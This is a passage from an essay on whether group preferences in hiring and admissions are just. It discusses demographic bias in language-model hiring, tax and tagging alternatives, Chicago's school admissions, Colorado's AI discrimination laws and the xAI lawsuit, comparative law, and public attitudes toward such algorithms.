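The preference might still do some good. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which large American companies called back applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 points more often. One of the models, GLM-5.1, favoured Black-sounding names by the same 1.6 points. The two biases would roughly cancel out for an applicant who sent half her applications to companies like those and half to firms using GLM-5.1, as Paseau and Saunders say unfair distributions can. But this would be luck, because GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap, and a firm that switched to it would end the preference without noticing.

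The help also does not reliably reach the people it would have to reach. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, and the size of the gap implies that the white-sounding name did better in about 1,460 of them. Many Black applicants would therefore lose an interview because of their names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, yet recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for men. The bias towards hiring women also appears outside American settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that all five models in a Japanese test gave higher scores to female-named candidates, and the difference was statistically significant in four.

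Whether an accident can discharge a duty depends on the kind of duty. If a software error pays your creditor from your account, the debt is gone, even though you never meant to pay it. Likewise, if the duty of justice required only a certain distribution, an accidental preference of the right size would satisfy it for the moment. But a factory owner who has never inspected the machines has not met the duty to keep workers safe just because nobody has been hurt yet. A duty to reduce inequality is more like the factory owner's, because it continues over time and somebody has to check whether the help is going to the right people and when it should stop. Employers who do not know about a preference cannot check either.

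A preference that nobody chose is also hard to defend to the people it disfavours. By Dworkin's standard, white or male candidates are entitled to have their interests count fully when an institution decides on its policy. Here nobody decided on the preference, and the employer may even have instructed the model to ignore race and gender, so the employer cannot tell these candidates that it weighed their loss against a gain to society.

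Once an employer learns of the gap, keeping the model becomes a choice, and the employer has to justify the preference like any other. But the employer may be unable to remove it. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by neutralising the patterns inside the models that correspond to race and gender, but they did this on models whose internal workings anyone can access. An employer that rents a closed model can only change its instructions, a method Karvonen and Marks found unreliable. Only the developer can remove the accidental preference from a closed model, and if lawmakers want a deliberate preference in its place, they will probably have to address the developer as well as the employer.

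## Whether taxes or measures of individual need would do better

Lawmakers who can make employers favour a disadvantaged group can also tax people with high incomes and pay people with low ones. Employers could then hire on merit, and nobody would lose a job because of their group. Taxes are therefore the obvious challenge to the fifth premise, that no better means of reducing the inequality is available. In the subsidy example, a cost-free transfer made everyone equal without reducing output. Real taxes discourage work, but other ways of redistributing income may discourage it too.

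### Why many economists would tax first

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argued in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* that redistributing income through laws other than the income tax discourages work as much as the tax does, and usually creates additional inefficiency. People decide how hard to work based on how much of an extra dollar they keep, regardless of whether a tax or some other rule takes the rest.

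Suppose people who earn $100,000 pay 30% of it in tax. A new law makes employers favour poorer candidates for promotion, which costs the high earners another 1% of whatever they earn, or $1,000 each. They then keep 69 cents of an extra dollar. If a quarter of the $1,000 is lost because some jobs go to people who do them less well than others would, the poor gain $750. If the government instead repealed the law and raised the tax to 31%, high earners would still keep 69 cents of an extra dollar and work as much as they did under the law, but the poor could have the whole $1,000.

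Kaplow and Shavell give a fuller example from accident law. If people who cause accidents pay for exactly the harm they do, everyone bears accident costs of $1,000 a year. A court could instead charge rich people more than the harm they cause and poor people less, but the rich would then take too much care and the poor too little. The table combines this redistributive rule with a 20% tax on income above $10,000. People with incomes below that level receive 20% of the shortfall, shown as a negative tax.

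| Income | Tax with redistributive rule | Accident costs | Total | New tax with efficient rule | Accident costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The new tax takes 21.5 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, which exactly replaces what the redistributive rule took. Everyone is as well off as before and has the same reason to work. But if incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the government collects an average of $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. The extra $250 is what the redistributive rule had wasted, and the government can share it out so that everybody gains.

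Taxes can also reach all rich and poor people, whereas a rule about accidents affects only the few who end up in a lawsuit. A hiring preference likewise helps only applicants close to the cutoff.

### Where the argument fails

The comparison assumes that someone will levy the tax. Kaplow and Shavell decline to say what courts should do if a legislature redistributes too little, though they doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. A university cannot levy taxes, so if the legislature will not act, the university has to choose between a preference and doing less about the inequality. The tax-first argument is therefore strong against a legislature that imposes preferences as a substitute for transfers, but much weaker against a university that adopts one.

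Everything in the accident example also has a price in dollars. Kaplow and Shavell accept that a government might give poor people housing instead of cash because it wants them to be housed. They point out that this reasoning does not carry over to accident law, since nobody wants the poor to have more accidents. It does carry over to jobs and university places. Someone who wants a disadvantaged group to hold more senior posts, perhaps to weaken a stereotype, will not be satisfied if its members receive money instead. A tax also cannot transfer days of freedom from one defendant to another.

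An income tax also treats people with the same income alike, whatever their group. Suppose the government taxes all income at a rate t and shares the revenue equally. If the groups' average incomes differ by G before tax, and nobody changes how much they work, the gap after tax is

$$(1-t)\,G$$

A 30% tax reduces a gap of $20,000 to $14,000, and only a 100% tax would close it. Someone who cares about inequality between individuals need not object to this, because the tax shrinks every other gap by the same proportion. But the tax doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking. If one group fills most of the bottom places before the tax, it still does afterwards, which is the pattern Eidelson considers so harmful.

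Kaplow and Shavell restrict their argument to the overall distribution of income and set aside payments that people deserve, so their argument does not apply to claims for the repair of past wrongs.

### Tagging

A tax system could take account of group membership as well as income. The economist George Akerlof argued for this in *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (1978). He saw the appeal of a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and treats everyone on the same income alike. But such a tax is expensive if it guarantees everybody a decent minimum. A "tag" is a trait, such as a disability, that identifies people likely to need help, so the government can confine the most generous support to them.

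Suppose 90 people earn $40,000 each and 10 people cannot work, and the government wants everyone to have at least $10,000. If it cannot tell who is unable to work, it can pay $10,000 to all 100 people, which requires a tax of about 28%. Each worker pays $11,111 and gets $10,000 back. If a tag identifies the 10, the government can pay only them, which requires a tax of only 2.8%. Each worker's net loss is $1,111 either way, but with the tag workers keep 97 cents of an extra dollar instead of 72, so the tax discourages work far less.

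A real tag is wrong in both directions. If 2 of the 10 people with the tag can work, and 2 people without it cannot, 2 workers get $10,000 they do not need and 2 people have nothing.

Tagging gives supporters of group preferences a partial answer to Kaplow and Shavell. Help that depends on race does not discourage work as help for people on low incomes does, because nobody can qualify for it by earning less. But if the help consists of jobs, the other waste remains, because employers do not hire on merit. The economics therefore supports group-based transfers more directly than group-based hiring, since a government that accepted tagging could pay money to the group and leave hiring alone.

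### A tax on height

Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009), in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, tested how far people would follow this logic. In their data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties, men over 72 inches tall earned an average of $17.28 an hour, and men under 70 inches earned $14.84. Nobody chooses their height, so it makes a good tag. They then calculated the taxes that would produce the greatest total well-being, on the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to a person who has less.

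Under the height tax, a tall man earning $50,000 pays about $4,500 more than a short man earning the same. Tall men as a group pay 7.1% of their average income to fund the transfer, and short men receive more than 13% of theirs. The gain over a tax that ignores height is worth 0.19% of total income, so the policy takes a lot of money from some people for a small overall improvement. A version that made nobody worse off would transfer only a few dollars per person per year.

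Most people find a height tax absurd, and Mankiw and Weinzierl challenge them to explain what is wrong with the reasoning behind it. The challenge also applies to the Priority View, because any measure of social good that gives more weight to gains for the worse off would justify some version of the tax. Mankiw and Weinzierl left race and gender out of the calculation because of the history of discrimination. But someone who defends a racial preference only because one race has a lower average income is using the argument for a height tax.

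One objection to the tax is that people with the same ability to earn should pay the same. A tall man on a low wage has reason to complain if he has to subsidise a short man on a high one, even if tall men usually earn more. He is in much the same position as Carl, who is poorer than Ben but belongs to the advantaged group. The economist Louis Kaplow replies that it is hard to see why society should give up large gains for its average member to protect equal treatment within an arbitrarily defined class. His reply is less persuasive when the gain is as small as 0.19%.

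A better response for supporters of racial preferences is that race differs from height in ways that matter to justice. Researchers disagree about whether tall men earn more because they gained confidence as teenagers or because they were better nourished as small children, but the tax calculation is the same either way. Most arguments for favouring a disadvantaged group, by contrast, depend on the inequality's causes or on its effects, such as stigma and segregated neighbourhoods, and short men do not live in separate neighbourhoods from tall men. But this response also means that a difference in average incomes is never enough by itself to justify a group preference.

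### Scoring neighbourhoods in Chicago

An institution can also try to measure disadvantage directly. Chicago's selective public high schools used racial quotas until 2009 and then switched to a formula based on where applicants live. The city rates about 800 census tracts, which are small districts used for counting the population, on six measures:

- family income
- single-parent households
- households whose first language is not English
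- home ownership
- adults' education
- test results at local schools

A tract's score is the average of its percentile ranks on the six measures. The city ranks the tracts by score and divides them into four tiers with roughly equal numbers of school-age children. A school with 200 places gives 60 to the applicants with the best academic scores, wherever they live, and 35 to the best in each tier. Academic scores run from 0 to 100 and combine an entrance exam, an earlier test and school grades.

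In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) simulated other ways of choosing among the same applicants for the two most selective schools. The table gives their results for one of these schools, Walter Payton College Prep. "Minority" means Black or Hispanic, and "low-income" means eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches.

| Admissions rule | Minority | Low-income | Average score |
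|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 21% | 15% | 99.1 |
| Neighbourhood tiers | 37% | 25% | 98.0 |
| Bonuses for race and income, set to match the tiers | 37% | 25% | 98.8 |
| 6.9 points for low income | 37% | 43% | 98.0 |
| 6.4 points for minority pupils | 53% | 28% | 98.0 |
| 5 points for low income, 2.6 for minority pupils | 48% | 40% | 98.0 |

The tiers raised both shares, but they also greatly increased the spread of scores within the school. Ellison and Pathak treated this as a drawback because teachers find it harder to fit lessons to a wider range of pupils. The standard deviation was 0.80 with admission by score alone and 2.71 with the tiers. Bonuses for race and income would have produced the same mix of pupils with a standard deviation of 1.34, so only 28% of the increase was needed to achieve that mix. At the other school, Northside, the figure was 22%.

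The tiers did poorly even at helping poor children. For any given share of low-income pupils, a purely racial preference would have caused less spread. Ellison and Pathak explain that a pupil from a poor neighbourhood who scores extremely well is unusual there, and may well not be poor. Suppose 90% of 10,000 children in a district are poor. If 1 in 1,000 poor children and 1 in 50 of the others reach the cutoff, 9 poor children and 20 others qualify, so more than two thirds of the district's successful applicants are not poor.

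This is evidence against using neighbourhoods as a proxy for need, but not against measuring need directly. A bonus for each low-income pupil would have given Payton the same minority share and average score as the tiers, but with 43% low-income pupils instead of 25%. Researchers at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that race-neutral criteria focus help on applicants who face real obstacles, while the people who gain from racial preferences are often privileged in other ways. The table supports this argument for criteria based on income, but not for those based on neighbourhood. The bonus for minority pupils adds 32 percentage points to the minority share but only 13 to the low-income share, which suggests that many of the extra minority pupils are not poor.

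Bonuses based on family income have problems too. The adviser who designed Chicago's plan preferred neighbourhood data partly because parents report their own eligibility for subsidised school lunches, usually with little checking, and might lie if a school place depended on it. The category is also very broad, since 86% of the city's eighth-grade pupils qualify, and it doesn't account for disadvantages such as violence at home.

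For racial integration, nothing Ellison and Pathak tried worked as well as using race. They gave the measures in the city's formula better weights, added pupils' own lunch status, and let a machine-learning method choose from 145 further facts about each tract. Even so, at least 40% of the extra spread at Payton, and more than 60% at Northside, was still unnecessary for reaching the minority share. Under the tiers, minority pupils at Payton were also an average of 3.2 points behind their classmates, compared with 1.8 under the matching bonuses for race and income. The larger gap could reinforce the stereotypes that a preference is meant to weaken.

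All these comparisons concern who gets in, and admission may not reduce inequality later. Angrist, Pathak and Zarate found in *Choice and Consequence* that attending one of Chicago's selective schools did not improve reading scores for the applicants favoured by the formula, and lowered their maths scores. Results were similar for applicants unlikely to benefit from the formula, so the formula's preference does not seem to be the cause. The schools may still help pupils get into good colleges or jobs. But if attending them does little for pupils, sharing out places more fairly will not achieve much.

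### When data on groups is enough

Rediet Abebe, Kasy's co-author, has since studied when it is worth predicting individuals' needs. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways of spending a fixed budget. For example, an education authority could pay for a system that predicts each pupil's needs, and then tutor those who need it most. Or it could tutor everyone in the worst-off schools, which costs nothing to plan but wastes some tutoring on pupils who are doing well.

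Let B be the budget, C the cost of tutoring every pupil, and p the price of the prediction system. On average, a share r of a school's pupils do not need help, and the schools are spread evenly from r(1 − g) to r(1 + g), so g measures how unequal they are. Tutoring whole schools is certain to do at least as well as perfect prediction if

$$\frac{p}{B} \ge r\,\big(1 - g\,(1 - B/C)\big)$$

The right-hand side is simply the share of tutoring that goes to pupils who do not need it. If r is one half, it takes these values:

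| Inequality between schools, g | Budget covers | Tutoring wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% of pupils | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% of pupils | 27.5% |
| 0.2 | 10% of pupils | 41% |
| 0.2 | 50% of pupils | 45% |

When schools are very unequal and money is short, the authority can spend only in schools where almost every pupil needs help, and prediction is worthwhile only if it costs less than 9.5% of the budget. Prediction is worth much more when schools are alike or there is enough money to reach the better ones. Shirali and colleagues prove similar results for other distributions of need and for tutoring whose benefit falls gradually as pupils need it less.

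They measure success by total welfare. In the basic model, a pupil who only just needs help gains as much from tutoring as the pupil who needs it most, so finding the very worst off has no special value. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would be willing to pay more for prediction.

The units in the model are schools, hospitals and neighbourhoods, but the same reasoning applies to race. Suppose 40% of a disadvantaged group and 60% of everyone else do not need help. Giving help to members of the disadvantaged group at random would waste 40% of it, so checking individuals' circumstances would be better if it cost less than 40% of the budget. Large groups with a lot of internal inequality are therefore poor targets for help meant to relieve need.

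Targeting neighbourhoods worked badly in Chicago, even though they are very unequal, because the schools also selected for exceptional scores. This made a pupil's neighbourhood a much less reliable guide to their circumstances. In the model, help depends on need alone, so Chicago's result does not contradict it. Neighbourhood data may therefore be good enough for deciding where to open a clinic but too crude for deciding who gets a place at a selective school.

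### Choosing projects that narrow a gap

A government can also try to reduce inequality between groups without treating any individual differently because of race. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* describes a hypothetical in which officials can pay for calculus teachers at 100 of 490 public schools in New York. The outcome is the share of pupils who take a college entrance exam, which was about 25% for Black and Hispanic pupils and about 40% for Asian pupils. A statistical model estimates how extra teachers would change that share for each of seven racial groups, and an algorithm then searches for the best 100 schools to fund. Disparity is the sum of the differences between every pair of groups.

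| Aim in choosing schools | Disparity | Change for Black pupils | Change for white pupils | Change for pupils of two or more races | Change for all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funding | 1.429 | – | – | – | – |
| Most exams taken in total | 1.435 | +1.21% | +1.48% | +0.47% | +0.97% |
| Least disparity | 1.386 | +1.76% | +0.42% | −1.35% | +0.66% |
| Least disparity, with no group losing | 1.394 | +1.78% | +0.74% | 0 | +0.85% |

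Choosing schools for the greatest total benefit slightly widens the disparity, because the model predicts larger gains for white pupils than for Black pupils. Choosing them to reduce disparity lowers it by 3%. But the plan with the least disparity leaves all seven groups worse off than the plan that forbids harming any group. Its disparity is lower only because it holds back some groups more than others. This is levelling down of the kind Parfit described, and a rule against harming any group prevents it while reducing disparity almost as much.

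The effects are small and depend on a deliberately simple model, so they don't show how New York should spend its money. The choice of schools also changes a great deal if officials divide pupils by gender as well as race. Still, the method has an advantage over a preference in admissions, because every pupil at a chosen school can take calculus, whatever their race, and no applicant loses a place. Schools that are not chosen may complain, but they could say the same about any way of spending limited money.

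### When a preference is the best means

If the aim is to relieve hardship, a group preference is rarely the best means. Taxes and benefits reach far more people, and an employer or university that can ask about applicants' circumstances can identify Ana and Carl without relying on their group. A group preference may still be the most convenient option, because many institutions already record race and gender, while checking a family's finances takes time. A university also saves on scholarships if the minority students it admits are well off. These advantages to institutions do not show that justice requires a group preference.

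The case for favouring a disadvantaged group is stronger when the inequality is in who holds the positions. Suppose nearly all the police officers in a city come from one group, and residents from the other group distrust them. Giving those residents money would not change who polices them, and favouring recruits from poor families would change it only slowly if both groups have many poor families. A preference for qualified recruits from the excluded group deals with the problem directly. Even then, the city should first check whether advertising in other districts or dropping an irrelevant entry requirement would work as well.

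Group membership can also be the best available evidence of an unmeasured disadvantage, such as a lack of family wealth that does not appear in income records. This justifies a preference for the group only until better evidence is available at a reasonable cost. An institution that aims both to integrate and to help the poor will usually do best by considering group membership and individual need together. At Payton, the combined bonuses achieved a minority share of 48% and a low-income share of 40%, each within five percentage points of what a bonus for that aim alone would have achieved.

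Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on who is choosing as well as on the aim. A legislature that wants to reduce income inequality has better tools than preferences in hiring, so it cannot claim that justice leaves it no alternative. A university in a state that refuses to use those tools can more plausibly claim that a preference is the best means open to it. It still has to explain why it favours Ben over Carl if it could have learned which of them needed the place more by asking about family income.

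## How the law and the public judge such preferences

The law may forbid a university from using a preference even when the university concludes that it is the best means available. Countries committed to equality have different rules on these preferences, and a lawsuit in Colorado has extended the dispute to algorithms.

### Colorado's exemption

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group, but it exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

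The AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that the definition contradicted itself by banning one kind of differential treatment and promoting another. It claimed that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by writing discrimination into law without sufficient justification. It also argued that the state would violate its right to free speech by forcing it to alter Grok's answers to suit the state's views on racial justice.

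The complaint quotes only the end of the exemption. The full clause covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. An employer expands its pool of applicants when it uses software to find promising people in districts where it has never recruited. But it could not safely have relied on the exemption to set a lower cutoff for some of them. Lending is less clear, since a bank expands its pool of customers by approving more loans. In any case, a state exemption could not authorise anything that federal law prohibits.

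The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law compelled discrimination as well as allowing it, because companies had to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups. The department predicted that companies facing liability would adjust their systems until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

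### What replaced it

Colorado's own officials had doubts about the law. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had to defend it in court, had called it "really problematic" the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The legislature then passed a replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

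Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops both the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exemption from it. The new act mostly requires companies to give people information. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system, and if it refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain what part the system played. That person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

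In Kasy's example, a company passed over Lakisha because an algorithm rated her as likely to have children. Under the act, she could learn what categories of data the system used and correct a wrong entry about her family, but she would have no right to have a prediction corrected. To claim discrimination, she would have to rely on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, as John would if he complained about a preference. The act confirms that using an algorithm is no defence to such a claim. It also divides liability between the software's developer and its user according to fault, and generally stops either from shifting its share to the other by contract.

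In Colorado, a deliberate preference therefore has the same legal status whether an automated system or a manager applies it. The act neither protects nor requires preferences. It may also do little to expose accidental preferences like those Gao and colleagues found in language models, because a list of data categories would not reveal that a model treats a name as a sign of race. The impact assessments required by the earlier law might have revealed this. The act does not cover bail or sentencing decisions, so it does not apply to a score like COMPAS.

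The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Weiser may be unable to enforce it for some time. A court order of 27 April bars him from acting on violations of the old law, or of a replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The act gives him until 1 January to adopt final rules, and if he does so that day, xAI will have until 29 January to file.

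The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had recorded neither a request nor a ruling by 16 November. So no court has decided whether the exemption was constitutional, and perhaps none will. The order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and xAI would probably have to, because its equal protection argument is against wording that the new act leaves out.

### Treatment and impact in American law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other traits, a practice American lawyers call disparate treatment. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule excludes a larger share of one group than of another. Disparate impact is unlawful if the employer cannot show that the job requires the rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's hiring rate is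 evidence of disparate impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

The employer with 200 applicants hires 60% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group, so the ratio of the disadvantaged group's hiring rate to the advantaged group's is one third. It could raise the ratio to four fifths by hiring 28 more applicants with weak files, all from the disadvantaged group. Or it could avoid unequal treatment by hiring the same share of applicants with weak files from each group.

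| Hiring rule | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Profit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files only | 60 | 20 | 24 |
| Strong files, plus weak files from the disadvantaged group | 60 | 48 | 18.4 |
| Strong files, plus 58% of weak files from each group | 83 | 67 | 10 |

The employer loses 5.6 units under the preference and 14 under the equal rule. This supports the Justice Department's claim that a law against disparate impact can push companies towards unequal treatment. But the employer could also defend its original rule. Among applicants with strong files, 80% would succeed, compared with 30% of the others, which is good evidence that the rule suits the job. Colorado's definition also left room for such a defence, since it counted only "unlawful" impact. The pressure to treat applicants unequally is greatest on employers who cannot tell whether a court would accept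 their defence.

In 1991 the US Congress confirmed the ban on disparate impact. The same act also prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race or sex. Employers therefore cannot use the method in Kasy and Abebe's simulation, or the more open alternative of keeping scores accurate and applying two cutoffs. The ban predates software that screens CVs, and courts may still have to decide whether the software's scores count as employment test scores.

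In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed employers to use some other kinds of preference, provided they were temporary, corrected a conspicuous imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. Goldman similarly holds that a preference should be a temporary departure from an otherwise sound rule.

The rules for universities have become steadily stricter. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ordered the medical school at Davis to admit Allan Bakke and struck down its 16 reserved places, but let universities consider race to achieve a diverse student body. Justice Lewis Powell, whose opinion decided the case, rejected countering discrimination in society at large as a justification. Universities therefore defended preferences in court for the next 45 years by citing the educational benefits of diversity. The argument that matters for distributive justice, that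 preferences make society more equal, had little legal weight even when preferences were lawful.

In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave minority applicants 20 of the 100 points needed to guarantee admission. On the same day, it upheld the approach of the university's law school, where staff considered race as one factor among many in each application. Justice David Souter objected that this distinction favoured universities that concealed what they were doing. His objection applies strongly to algorithms, because every applicant can see how large a preference is when it is a fixed bonus, but not when it is left to a committee's discretion.

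In 2023 the Court also rejected the law school's approach when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the benefits the universities claimed were too vague for judges to assess, that race counted against some applicants in a competition for limited places, and that the programmes had no clear end. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may credit the courage or skill they showed. John's university, with its two cutoffs, would easily lose such a case.

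*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), by the legal scholar Jason Bent, is the main study of algorithmic preferences under American law. It concluded that both the employment statutes and the Constitution left room for designing fair algorithms with race in mind. Its constitutional analysis is now mostly of historical interest, since it relied on decisions that the 2023 ruling undermined. The ruling did not overturn the employment decisions of 1979 and 1987, but its reasoning has made them less secure.

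### The federal campaign against state laws

The Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado case is part of a wider effort by the Trump administration. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links it to a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to litigate over AI, and to a national framework for AI legislation proposed in March 2026. The president had already told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although rejected applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

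The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, then warned in a proposed policy statement that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted in July that Colorado's law was at the centre of this federal pushback although the state had already abandoned it.

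The warning is reasonable about secret adjustments, because an employer that pays for a prediction of job performance is misled if the vendor adds points for some groups without saying so. Once the vendor discloses the adjustment, critics can no longer object that the employer is misled, only that the preference is unfair. Unadjusted outputs may not be neutral either. Nine of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-sounding names without being prompted to, so a company that corrected them would also be steering their outputs.

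### Canada and the European Union

American judges disagree about whether a guarantee of equality allows such preferences, but Canada's constitution explicitly allows them. Section 15 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality without discrimination, and provides that this does not rule out programmes whose object is to improve the conditions of disadvantaged individuals or groups.

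The Supreme Court of Canada applied the provision in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The government had given three Indigenous communities the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours. Commercial fishers, most of them not Indigenous, fished in protest and argued that the licence discriminated against them because of their race. The Court upheld the licence, ruling that the Charter protects a programme if it genuinely aims to improve a group's situation and the group is disadvantaged on a ground such as race or sex.

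The Canadian test concerns a programme's purpose. A government must have rational grounds for thinking the programme will help, but it need not prove that it does. Kasy and Abebe's approach is more demanding in this respect, because it judges a rule by its measured effect on the distribution of outcomes. A lending preference that drove borrowers into default could pass the Canadian test if its designers had reasonably expected it to help, but it would fail Kasy and Abebe's audit.

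The Charter binds governments, but Canadian human rights codes protect similar programmes by private employers and universities. Canada's Employment Equity Act goes further by requiring federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines, to take positive measures until women, Indigenous people, people with disabilities and visible minorities are reasonably represented in their workforce. These employers need not hire anyone unqualified.

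The European Union takes a middle position. Its treaties and directives let member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, race and other traits. The Court of Justice has set the limits in cases about women's employment. In 1995 it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar German rule because that rule let an individual man's circumstances outweigh the preference. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to women over better-qualified men.

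Ben and Carl would do the job equally well. Under the European approach, an employer could favour Ben's group only if it also considered Carl's situation, and Carl might then get the job because his need is greater. This answers most of Carl's complaint. The standard is hard to apply to an algorithm, because a bonus added to every score in a group is automatic unless somebody reviews the close cases. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) think that EU law could still allow positive action by algorithm, but that the same system would probably be illegal in the United States.

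The EU requires a preference in one area, the boards of large listed companies. A 2022 directive set targets for the share of women and men on these boards. Companies that miss the targets must choose the candidate of the underrepresented sex when two candidates are equally qualified, unless there are exceptional reasons not to.

Whether a preference is legal does not settle whether it is just. If it did, a preference could become unjust when a company moved its hiring software from Toronto to Texas, even if the applicants' circumstances were the same in both places. Laws can also be plainly unjust, as Texas law was when the state's university turned Sweatt away in 1946. And a legislature may have good reason to ban some just preferences if it doubts that officials can tell them apart from unjust ones.

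But the law does affect who has which duties. An employer that adopts a preference a court would immediately strike down achieves nothing and risks being sued for damages. Any duty to reduce the inequality then falls more heavily on legislators, and the employer should look first to lawful methods such as recruiting more widely. Announced rules also create expectations. Applicants in a country that bans preferences have planned on the assumption that nobody will apply one, so they have a stronger complaint against a university that secretly does.

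### What people think of such algorithms

Lima and colleagues ran two online experiments with 1,193 people in the United States. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that scored job applicants, and in the other, 595 read about one that scored defendants for bail decisions. Most participants also learned that, among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, the algorithm either favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured privileged groups, or treated all groups equally. The rest learned nothing about groups. Everyone then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

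The table shows differences in average ratings of fairness (on a scale from 0 to 6) and support (from −3 to 3).

| Comparison | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: equal treatment above favouring marginalised groups | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Fairness: favouring marginalised groups above favouring privileged groups | 0.90 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Support: equal treatment above favouring marginalised groups | 0.94 | 1.71 |
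| Support: favouring marginalised groups above favouring privileged groups | 1.09 | 0.37 (not significant) |

In both experiments, people rated equal treatment highest. In hiring, they clearly preferred an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups to one that favoured privileged groups. In bail, they gave the two similarly low ratings. Bengtson argues that preferences are easier to defend where people do not compete, which might lead one to expect the opposite pattern. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have been thinking of possible victims of crime, and that they may see offending as more a matter of individual choice.

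In hiring, more liberal participants more strongly preferred the algorithm favouring marginalised groups to the one favouring privileged groups. The gap in support grew by 0.55 points with each step towards the liberal end of a five-point scale, or about 2.2 points across the whole scale. The most conservative participants saw little difference between the two algorithms. In bail decisions, race mattered more, and participants from racial minorities rated the algorithm favouring marginalised groups 0.79 points fairer than white participants did.

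In Lima and colleagues' experiments, liberals judging hiring and racial minorities judging bail rated equal treatment fairer on average than this algorithm, as other participants did, though by a smaller margin. In hiring, the gap shrank by only 0.04 points with each step towards the liberal end of the political scale, so even the most liberal participants rated equal treatment more than a point fairer. In bail, the figures imply a gap of about 1.4 points among minority participants and 2.3 among white ones. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict its conclusion that the liberal and minority participants judged the algorithm as favourably as equal treatment.

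The experiments also tested whether information about injustice changes people's minds. A third of participants first read two paragraphs about how employers or courts have discriminated against marginalised groups, and still do. Another third only rated how fair such decisions are in their country, and the rest did neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated any of the algorithms. Reading the two paragraphs did make participants rate bail decisions as slightly less fair, so some people seem to have accepted the information without concluding that an algorithm should compensate for the injustice.

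This result warrants caution. Participants on average already thought hiring and bail decisions unfair, so many of them learned nothing new from the paragraphs. Each combination of conditions had only about 50 people, too few to detect a small effect. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited participants for the paragraph conditions a week after the others, having seen that the rating exercise alone had no effect. The bail experiment did not have this flaw and gave the same result.

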